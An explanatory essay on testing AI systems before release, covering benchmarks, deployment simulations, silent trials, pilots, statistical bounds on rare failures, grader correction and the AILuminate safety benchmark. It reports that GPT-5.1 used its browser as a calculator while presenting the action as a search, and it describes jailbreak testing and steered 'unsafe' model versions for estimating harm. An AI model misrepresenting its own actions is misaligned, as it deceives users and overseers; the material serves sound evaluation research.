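# Pilots and benchmarks as ways of finding AI risks before release

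## Benchmarks, pilots and the steps between them

Before an AI system goes on general release, its developer or buyer usually tests it to see whether it works and what harm it could do. Most of these tests are benchmarks or pilots. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems under the same conditions. A pilot is a trial of a system in its intended setting, limited in scale and time. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they leave out most of the circumstances in which people will use the system. Pilots include those circumstances, but they cost more and sometimes put the people involved at risk. Several intermediate tests combine features of both.

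### One chatbot, six tests

A US state agency might want to replace the language model in a chatbot that answers residents' questions about SNAP, the federal food benefits programme. A resident who has received cash from a relative might ask the chatbot whether she must report it. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) use a question of this kind in *LLMs in social services*, for California, where the gift counts as income. They note that chatbots generally answer it correctly but can still tell people that they need not report the money.

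The agency would probably start with a benchmark. Gosciak and colleagues built one with 770 multiple-choice questions, and two experts confirmed each answer. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) uses 459 scenarios with scoring criteria that SNAP specialists checked, and the top score was 76.93% as of 12 October 2026. The agency learns from such a score how the new model handles questions that somebody thought to write down.

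However, residents don't write like examiners. The woman with the cash gift may mention it halfway through a message about her electricity bill. A deployment simulation picks up cases like hers by replaying past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. The company takes recent conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. The user can't answer that reply, so the simulation shows only one turn of a conversation.

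Past conversations also become outdated. In a silent trial (also called shadow mode), the new model would receive today's questions alongside the old chatbot, and the agency would store the new model's answers without showing them to anyone. Hospitals test diagnostic software this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in which radiologists could not see what the AI had flagged. The reason for this extra step, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, is that live data reflect the actual mix of cases and the actual workflow, which old records may not. For the benefits chatbot, a silent trial would reveal problems caused by a rule that changed last week or a broken link to the agency's policy database.

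In the steps so far, nobody has acted on an answer. In a user study, researchers recruit people and watch what they do with the system on set tasks. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits a 45-question test, with chatbot suggestions for some of them and none for the rest. On the easy questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. A caseworker who knows that the cash gift counts may tell the client it doesn't because the chatbot said so.

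In a limited live pilot, a small group uses the system for real. Nava, a company that builds software for US public services, ran one in Los Angeles County for a related chatbot. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that the pilot lasted 14 weeks and included 61 caseworkers at six organisations. Nava learned from the caseworkers that the chatbot could not list nearby shelters or hotlines, and that they worried about passing on outdated rules. A benchmark of eligibility rules would not reveal the problem with shelters, because it has no questions about them. In our imagined county, a pilot would also be the first test in which a household could lose money over the unreported gift.

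The last step is staged release, in which the agency opens the chatbot to one county at a time and can still reverse the rollout. Wider use reveals failures that were too rare to appear in the pilot. The users now also include people who did not volunteer, some of whom will try to misuse the chatbot.

| Step | Are the inputs real? | Are the users real? | Does the output have real effects? | Risk that first becomes visible |
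|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Usually not; people write or select them for the test | No | No | Wrong answers to questions that somebody foresaw |
| Deployment simulation | Yes, but recorded with an older system | No; past users cannot reply | No | Faults in ordinary use for which nobody wrote a test |
| Silent trial | Yes, and current | Yes, but nobody sees the output | No | Faults from new conditions and from the surrounding software |
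| User study | Usually not; researchers set the tasks | Recruited people | Only inside the study | People trusting wrong output or ignoring right output |
| Limited live pilot | Yes | Yes, a small group | Yes | Harm to the people concerned, and gaps in local knowledge |
| Staged release | Yes | Yes, in growing numbers | Yes | Rare failures, overload and deliberate misuse |

A developer who completes one step in the table has not necessarily covered the earlier steps. A silent trial uses real inputs but doesn't show how a caseworker reacts to a wrong answer, which a user study with invented questions can show. Few systems go through all six steps, and where the law does not prescribe a test, the developer chooses. The US standards institute NIST chose three levels for its own programme. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and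 colleagues, 2024) lists them as model testing, red teaming and field testing. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, has no row in the table because testers can do it at almost any step.

### Three jobs that a test can do

When the agency tests for risk, it could want to discover a failure nobody had thought of, estimate how often a known failure will occur, or choose between two candidate systems. A test that is good for one of these purposes can be poor for another.

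Discovering unexpected faults requires varied inputs and someone who examines the outputs with an open mind. Benchmarks are weak at this because their scoring rules register only the faults their designers expected. Deployment simulations, silent trials and live pilots do better if someone audits the outputs. Red teaming suits failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Williams and colleagues describe how GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, habitually used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which they call "calculator hacking". Looking back at earlier releases, they found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed this behavior before the model's release.

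To estimate how often a failure occurs, testers need a sample that resembles real use and a fixed way of counting. A test made up of hard questions measures only the failure rate on hard questions. The unaided caseworkers in Los Angeles answered only 49% of the test correctly, but this doesn't show how often they give clients wrong advice, because Gosciak and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose and caseworkers said that only about half of them reflected day-to-day situations. Deployment simulations and silent trials are the best methods for estimating frequency. A live pilot can also work if the failure is common enough to appear in a small group. Every method has a lowest frequency it can estimate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts this limit at about one in 200,000 messages for the replay method.

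Calculator hacking also shows that a method capable of finding a failure can greatly underestimate how common it will be. For the later model GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted the behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the live product.

A test for choosing between candidates doesn't need to measure failure rates accurately. The rates can all be too high or too low, as long as the test ranks the candidates correctly and gives them the same inputs. Benchmarks exist for this purpose, but simulated conversations can also be used. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes to reject bad versions of its customer service agents. Among other things, this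 caught versions that failed when calling other software. Nubank still relies on live evaluation to decide whether to deploy.

Even the ranking of models can depend on the test setup, though. Vals AI ran twelve models on the same SNAP scenarios, first with a single question and no web search, then with web search and the ability to ask the beneficiary follow-up questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from first to seventh, and MiniMax-M3 rose from seventh to second. An agency that used the first ranking to choose a model for a chatbot with search and follow-up questions would have chosen badly. A benchmark of models also hardly helps an agency decide whether to use a chatbot at all. For that, the agency needs a user study or a live pilot with a comparison group that works without the system.

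### Terms for judging a test

The reversal in the SNAP ranking is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test of single questions measures knowledge of the rules, but giving good advice also involves asking the client what she left out. When models could do this in the Vals AI study, their average score rose from 28.2% to 52.7%. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles describing them offered evidence of construct validity.

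Predictive validity is a narrower concept. It is the degree to which a test result forecasts what happens in real use, so one can check it only afterwards. OpenAI checked it for its replay method and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. For example, the estimate before release might have been 15 in 100,000 when the true rate was 10.

One reason for such errors is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it receives in use. If Congress changes the work requirements for food benefits in July, conversations from May will contain few questions about the new rule.

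Every result also depends on what the system is compared with: current practice, an earlier model or a reference system. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, for example, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system they had built for Colorado's unemployment office to draft follow-up questions to claimants and employers. Its questions were much better than those in the historical records but no better than those adjudicators wrote unaided during the same trial, and it saved no time. A plausible explanation is that staff write better questions when they know that somebody will assess them. An agency that had looked only at the old records would have credited the software with an improvement that a control group achieved without it.

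Finally, a grader has to decide whether an output counts as a failure. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls human graders the most reliable but notes that they do not scale. It also notes that a model acting as judge can be inconsistent from run to run and may share the biases of the system under test. If the chatbot replies that cash gifts count as income "but small ones rarely matter", a rule that looks for the words "count as income" would pass the answer, but an experienced caseworker would probably fail it.

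### Where the practice comes from

Exposing a few people before exposing many is a much older practice than AI. Drug developers look for safe doses and toxic effects in small phase 1 trials, early signs of benefit and side effects in phase 2, and proof of benefit in large phase 3 trials. They keep monitoring the drug once it is on the market. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) applied these phases to medical AI in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, with the caveat that an AI tool's effect depends on how its users understand and trust it. Software engineers similarly send a new version to a small share of users, watch the error rates, and then widen the release or withdraw it. GPT-2 is an early example of staged release for a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but, citing possible misuse, published only its smallest version. It released larger versions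 in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI could have stopped before any of these stages, but unlike engineers in a normal software rollout, it could not withdraw a version after releasing it, because anyone could download the models.

### Pilots that look for harm and pilots that look for success

A company may run a pilot to find out what goes wrong, or to show customers and funders that the product works. Both kinds of pilot can use the same software, offices and number of weeks, but they differ in what people record. A team that is looking for harm decides in advance which harms it will count, records what users did with each answer, gives clients a way to complain, and follows cases long enough for the damage to appear. For the unreported cash gift, that could take months, because the household may not hear of the problem until it next renews its benefits. The team also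 needs a rule for stopping the pilot. Evidence of success, such as usage, satisfaction and time saved, is easier to record.

The Los Angeles pilot lies in between. Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025) reported that the evaluation would help programme leaders refine the chatbot before a wider launch, which is a good reason to look for faults. The published summary by Chen and colleagues covers accuracy, usage (about 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot), satisfaction, workload and reading level. None of these outcomes measures how many clients got wrong advice or lost benefits, and the accuracy figure comes from the experiment with hypothetical questions. Nava PBC did hear complaints about missing local information and outdated rules, but as reasons why caseworkers used the tool less. The concern about outdated rules also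 pointed to a possible hazard, and a pilot that kept a list of hazards would have checked whether any answers were out of date.

Medicine has the same gap, despite its long experience with trials. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies that compared such systems with usual care or non-AI tools. Only two had specified safety outcomes in advance. None reported how often clinicians overrode or relied on the AI, so readers cannot tell whether clinicians caught the system's errors or passed them on to patients. The problem extends beyond AI research. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, notes that many trial reports give inadequate information on harms.

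A trial in live use can be designed to measure harm. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients, in which the main outcome was a kind of harm, treatment failure within 14 days. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. Independent reviewers also examined the adverse events and found no sign of danger from the AI. A trial of that size can still miss rare harms, but its investigators at least looked for safety problems before reporting that they saw none. Most pilots have no reported safety findings, which is compatible with almost any amount of harm.

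## How much a test of limited size can show

If nobody is seriously harmed in a pilot, the system may be safe, or the pilot may have been too small to reveal the danger. Statisticians can work out how common a harm could be and still not appear. For a pilot with no failures, they can use a short formula called the rule of three.

### The rule of three

Suppose a pilot has n participants, and the system has a chance p of seriously harming each one. If the participants are independent of one another, the chance that none of them is seriously harmed is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. When no one is seriously harmed, statisticians by convention reject any value of p that would have given this result less than a 5% chance. The highest value not rejected satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly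 −p, so the highest value, called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the formula to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients. For smaller groups, Carter and Woolson's *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (2004) gives the exact bound, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the chance of error the investigators accept. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients take a protective drug with it and none loses any hearing, the investigators can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the protective drug is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because the harm is so common without protection.

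For a pilot with 1,000 participants and no serious harm, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. For a company with that many users, such a pilot would be compatible with serious harm to as many as 3.6 million people. Lowering the bound to one in a million, or 1,200 people, would require a pilot with three million participants.

The figure of 3.6 million is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use the rule of three, which gives this kind of limit, to assign a frequency to side effects that turn up only after a drug is on the market. Treating the limit as an estimate makes some of these side effects appear more common than they are.

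The same article notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, where the bound is much higher. If 50 of the 1,000 participants speak mainly Spanish, the bound for Spanish speakers is about 6%. The Los Angeles chatbot pilot had 61 caseworkers. Even if Nava had counted serious errors and found that the chatbot caused none, up to 4.8% of similar caseworkers might still make one because of it over a similar period.

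One harmed person among 1,000 raises the upper bound on the rate of harm only from 0.3% to about 0.47%. A team that would celebrate a pilot with no harm but cancel one with a single case is reacting to a difference that chance could easily produce. The cause of a single serious case may still be worth investigating.

The formula also assumes that someone looked for the harm thoroughly and for long enough, a point that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes to medical reviewers. It assumes too that the participants are independent of one another and a fair sample of later users. Each of these assumptions is often false in tests of AI systems.

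### The chance of seeing a rare failure

If a failure occurs with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million replies, a developer who examines one million has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A developer who finds nothing might conclude that the failure doesn't exist. Yet language models in general use process billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. At one billion a day, the failure would happen about 100 times daily.

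OpenAI gives one failure in 200,000 replies as the limit for its replay method. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that rare, a developer needs about 600,000 replies. A sample of 200,000 contains one such failure on average, but 37% of samples that size contain none. Estimating the rate takes even more data. A developer would have to examine about two million replies to find ten of these failures, and even then the 95% interval for the expected number would run from about 5 to 18.

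Testers also have to recognise a failure when it occurs. Williams and colleagues argue that replaying real conversations largely reduces the problem of coverage to having enough conversations and an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. If the audit detects only half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many replies, 1.2 million instead of 600,000. Before checking how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. For a 95% chance of catching a behaviour at that rate, a developer would need roughly 100,000 replies with a perfect audit, or a million with an audit that detected one case in ten.

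### Graders that raise false alarms

600,000 replies are too many for people to read, so another model usually grades them. That model will miss some failures and flag some harmless replies, and the second error is more serious when failures are rare.

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 replies are real failures. The grader has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags nine of them. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 100 of the 99,990 harmless replies. Although this grader would be excellent by most standards, a developer who saw about 109 flags and counted them all as failures would overestimate the failure rate elevenfold. If an improved model had no failures at all, the count would fall only from about 109 to 100, and the developer could easily mistake the improvement for noise.

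Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect diagnostic tests, and they correct for it with a formula named after Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model graders. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, it follows from adding up the two sources of flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

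Solving for the true rate gives the version in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, the formula gives (109 − 100) / 0.899, or 10 per 100,000, which is correct. It works only if the grader does better than chance, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

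In practice the developer doesn't know the false-positive rate and has to estimate it from replies that people have labelled. With 100,000 replies that people have confirmed to be harmless, the estimate would typically be between 0.08% and 0.12%. The formula gives a corrected failure rate of 32 per 100,000 if the estimate is 0.08%, and −12, which is impossible, if it is 0.12%. So even after people had labelled that many replies, the developer would be unsure whether the failure exists.

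Real calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and calibrated it on 164 pairs. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper used these rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs. Such a correction can work for something common. But the false-positive rate is based on only three mistakes, and two more would have raised it from 3.2% to 5.3%. An uncertainty of that size makes the correction worthless for a failure that affects one reply in 10,000.

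A weak grader makes the corrected failure rate unreliable even when failures are common. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of harmless or correct outputs that the grader rightly passes. This number is also the denominator of the correction formula, so as it approaches zero, the formula magnifies any error in the numerator without limit. The grader in the example scores a very good 0.899, but the correction still fails because false alarms are ten times as common as real failures. A developer therefore has to compare the false-positive rate with the failure rate, as well as checking the grader's overall quality.

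Fiedler's main concern is the shortcut of calibrating a grader on one model's answers and using the same correction when comparing it with another model. In a test on biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, hardly better than guessing. In one case from this comparison, the shared correction made the wrong model look more accurate, with apparent confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, when the grader was sufficiently better at grading one model than the other, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one. A method called PPI++, which uses human labels for each model separately, performed better but requires more labelling.

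When failures are rare, it is usually better to have people check the replies that the grader flags. In the example, someone would read the 109 flagged replies out of 100,000 and find nine real failures. They would not see the one failure that the grader missed, so the count would be 10% too low. Counting every flag as a failure would make it about 1,000% too high.

### Participants who resemble one another

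Suppose the 1,000 people in the pilot are patients at five clinics, 200 at each. Patients at one clinic share its doctors, its record system and often a language or an income level. If the AI system mishandles one patient's record, it is more likely to mishandle others at the same clinic. This violates the rule of three's assumption that the 1,000 results are independent.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a within-clinic correlation, r, which is 0 if patients at the same clinic are no more alike than patients at different ones, and 1 if one patient's outcome determines the outcome of every other patient there. A pilot with n patients in total and m per clinic carries about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent patients. With 200 patients per clinic, even a small correlation of 0.05 makes the divisor 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 1,000 patients provide about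 as much information as 91 independent ones. Using 91 in the rule of three raises the rough bound from 0.3% to 3.3%.

Recruiting more patients at the same clinics barely helps. If the correlation between results from patients at the same clinic is 0.05, five clinics can never provide more information than 100 independent patients, however many they enrol. By comparison, 1,000 patients spread evenly across 50 clinics would provide as much information as about 513 independent patients. Adding patients at the five clinics also cannot reveal any errors the system makes in reading the output of a scanner that none of them owns.

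Conversations in chatbot tests are also clustered, because one person tends to ask similar questions in similar words. If 1,000 users have 50 conversations each and nothing goes wrong, treating the 50,000 conversations as independent gives an upper bound of 6 failures per 100,000. With a correlation of 0.05 among each user's conversations, the bound rises to about 21 per 100,000. Developers who report the number of conversations without the number of users make their test seem more informative than it was.

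When a test has produced some failures, researchers can allow for clusters by resampling. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the researchers drew 82 whole papers at random, with repeats, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the result varied. Because they drew whole papers rather than single pairs, their estimate of uncertainty included the variation between papers. The method doesn't work for a pilot with no failures, since every resample will also have none. It also reveals little about differences between clinics when there are only five.

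### When the mix of tasks changes

A test could mislead its users even with a perfect grader and a huge number of independent trials. Suppose an agency is choosing between two systems. System A is very reliable on short tasks and poor on long ones, while System B is mediocre on both. Short tasks make up 90% of the benchmark, perhaps because they are cheaper to write and grade, but only 40% of the tasks in real use.

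| System | Failures on short tasks | Failures on long tasks | Failures on the benchmark (10% long) | Failures in use (60% long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| B | 3% | 5% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

A does better on the benchmark, but B would fail about a third less often in use. Neither system changed between the test and the release, and the benchmark measured both correctly on the tasks it contained. The two systems are equally safe when about 29% of tasks are long, and B is safer above that share. A larger benchmark with the same share of long tasks would only make the agency more confident in the wrong choice.

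The remedy is to report the failure rate for each kind of task and weight the rates by the mix the agency expects. This requires the agency to know its mix and the benchmark to include enough tasks of each kind. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks with 10% long ones has only 100 long tasks. A would fail on about ten of them and B on about five. The 95% intervals for their failure rates, roughly 5% to 18% and 2% to 11%, overlap so much that the agency could not be sure B is better even on long tasks. Testing equal numbers of short and long tasks would give the agency a better comparison, although the average score would then match neither the old benchmark nor real use. Reweighting also works only for differences that somebody thought to record. If failures happen mostly when users change their minds halfway through a task, splitting the tasks by length will not help much.

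### Estimating failures that no test has shown

The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without using any tricks to get round their safeguards. When each model gave only its single most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. But language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and give instructions the next time. After 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama had looked safer than Qwen with fewer attempts, until the order changed at around 1,000.

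Making ten thousand attempts per request takes too much computation for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, an old technique for estimating how often rare events happen. They make an unsafe version of the model, one that often produces harmful replies, by altering its internal activations, for example to weaken its tendency to refuse. For each reply, they calculate how likely the original model would have been to write the same text, and weight the reply accordingly.

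Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version produces the reply about 50 times. The tester counts each of these as a thousandth of a failure, because the original model is a thousand times less likely to give the reply. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 attempts, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's actual rate. With 500 attempts on the original model, the tester would have had about a 5% chance of seeing the reply even once.

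The unsafe version must not differ too much from the original. If it writes harmful replies that the original would almost never write, those replies get weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few samples that happen to have larger weights. To avoid this, Angell and colleagues try many settings on a tenth of the requests and choose the one that should give the steadiest estimates. They can also blend the two models, or have the unsafe version write only the first few words and the original finish the reply.

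The estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer attempts. About 500 attempts were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. Brute-force sampling is a weaker check on rarer failures because it used only 10,000 attempts per request. By the rule of three, 10,000 attempts without a failure show only that the probability is below 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no brute-force failures from the comparison. The experiment cannot confirm their smallest estimates, some of which are as low as five in a trillion.

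The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. It also depends on the grader, since it estimates how often the grader would call a reply harmful. The tester has to name the kind of harm in advance to build the unsafe version. The experiments covered fairly small models that answered single messages without a separate reasoning stage.

Even a tester who accurately estimates the chance of a harmful reply to one request learns little about similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get round the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who had tried only the original wording would have thought the model safe on that subject. Testers therefore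 also need to know how risk varies across the requests that users will send.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate from a limited test to a larger number of queries. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model will show the unwanted behaviour, even if it never did so in the test, and then use only the ten riskiest queries. In a test of 1,000 queries, the probability for the riskiest is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the probability for the tenth riskiest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. If these levels rise in a regular way, the researchers can extend the pattern to estimate the probability for the riskiest query in 10,000 or 100,000.

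The method relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. It converts each query's probability p of producing the behaviour into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks the exponent of the highest expected probability by the same proportion. For example, if one query in 100 has at least a 10^−8 chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−6 chance, the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. At one query in 10,000 it should be 4.5, and at one in 100,000 about 3.4, which is a chance of roughly 4 in 10,000, far higher than any probability found in the test.

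Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest, was too low 72% of the time. Their method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Replay forecasts are typically much more accurate, but replay can't predict failures this rare.

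Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, as a convenient substitute for harm. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts remained accurate and were right 75% of the time about whether some query would produce the keyword in more than half of its replies. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could replace the handcrafted sentences, which would make the two methods complementary. In a first attempt, they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easy test because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

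To forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones, a developer has to extend the line over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts over three at most, and they warn that a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. They also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. Past conversations may be similar enough to what ordinary users will ask later. But people trying to misuse a model change their queries when the first ones fail, and may end up making kinds of request that weren't in the sample.

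## Benchmark comparisons and how well they predict

Before anyone can estimate a failure rate, someone has to choose the test requests and define a failure. A benchmark's developers do both, and they also decide how many failures to accept. AILuminate's developers have published most of these decisions for their chatbot safety benchmark.

### How MLCommons built AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit that began with speed tests for AI systems, released a trial version of its safety benchmark in 2024. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains how the MLCommons working group built version 1.0.

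The group started with a list of 12 hazards. Five are physical, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Five are nonphysical, such as hate, defamation and privacy breaches. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards in some products but not in others. For each hazard, the group wrote rules that separate acceptable replies from violations. For example, a chatbot may describe nerve gas but not help anyone make it.

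The grades depend on how these rules define a violation. Under the rule for specialised advice, a reply about medical, legal, financial or electoral matters passes if it includes a disclaimer, and graders do not check whether the advice is correct. If a chatbot told the woman with the cash gift that she need not report it but should confirm this with a professional, the reply would pass even if she did have to report it. A good grade in this category therefore shows only that the chatbot warns its users.

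Three suppliers then wrote the prompts, spread evenly over the hazards and over two types of user: one who asks for harmful material directly, and one who uses a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can request the practice set, and anyone can download a tenth of it. The official set, which determines the grades, is secret. Because the two sets come from the same pool, a much better score on the practice set than on the official one would raise the suspicion that the developer had trained the system on the practice prompts.

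Several language models jointly grade the replies. To prepare them, MLCommons paid two companies to label a sample of replies, with three people voting on each. It tuned the graders to miss as few violations as possible, even though this caused more false alarms. It also keeps the graders' identity secret, because a developer who had the graders could use them to block every reply they would flag and get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe.

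The last step turns the share of violating replies into a grade. Only the top grade has a fixed limit. For the others, MLCommons divides the system's share of violations by that of a reference system. It takes the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The table applies these rules to two invented reference scores, 240 violations (2%) and 120 violations (1%).

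| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 replies if the reference has 240 | Violations in 12,000 replies if the reference has 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–120 | 13–60 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121–359 | 61–179 |
| Fair | From 1.5 times to just under 3 times | 360–719 | 180–359 |
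| Poor | At least 3 times | 720 or more | 360 or more |

A system with 100 violations would fall from Very Good to Good when the reference improved, even though its own replies had not changed. MLCommons designed the grades this way because it wants expectations to rise as the technology improves. As a result, buyers can use the grade to compare a system with others, but not to estimate how many harmful replies to expect.

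The graders' false alarms push the ratio of each system's violation rate to the reference's towards 1, which makes systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a system violates the rules in 1% of replies and the reference in 2%, so the system should get a Very Good. If the graders also flag 3% of harmless replies, the measured rates are about 4.0% and 4.9%. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the system gets a Good. Ghosh and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that false alarms do limited damage because they inflate the reference score as well.

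Another weakness of the single-hazard grades is that each depends on only 1,000 prompts. A system with no violations on those prompts would be graded Excellent, but by the rule of three its true violation rate could still be 0.3%, three times the limit for that grade.

MLCommons (2025) added French to AILuminate in version 1.1, in February 2025, and now presents AILuminate as a family of tests with no common version number. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese, as well as jailbreak tests, whose prompts are designed to get around a model's safeguards. It lists totals of 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models. A standard for AI agents is in development.

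The jailbreak tests cover an important risk that ordinary AILuminate grades miss. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. In a preliminary study for version 1.0, PRISM Eval used software that kept revising its prompts, which raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. An ordinary grade therefore applies only to users who don't keep revising their prompts. It also covers only single replies, since the safety test for chatbots excludes hazards that need a longer conversation to appear. Ghosh and colleagues state that the list of hazards is for classifying content and was not developed to assess the risk of actual harm.

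### The case for benchmarks

Despite these limits, benchmarks are cheap and quick to run. Running the dozens of benchmarks that accompany a new model can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, whereas Nava's pilot in Los Angeles took more than three months. Unlike with a pilot, a developer can repeat a benchmark every week, and outsiders can run it on competing companies' models under the same conditions.

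Repeating a benchmark is especially useful for catching regressions, which are faults that a new version has and the old one did not. Both versions answer the same prompts, so the tester can look at the prompts on which they differ. For example, if the old version fails 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 35, with 15 failures in common, the new version has failed 20 prompts that the old one passed and passed five that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would happen about once in 250 tests. If a pilot gave each version to a separate group of 1,000 users and found the same numbers of failures, a difference that large would happen by chance about once in 25 pilots. The benchmark gives stronger evidence because it removes the differences between users.

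Benchmarks are also one of the few ways to test for abilities that are too dangerous to test in a pilot with the public, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with such weapons. The companies acted on these results even though nobody could compare them with actual attacks.

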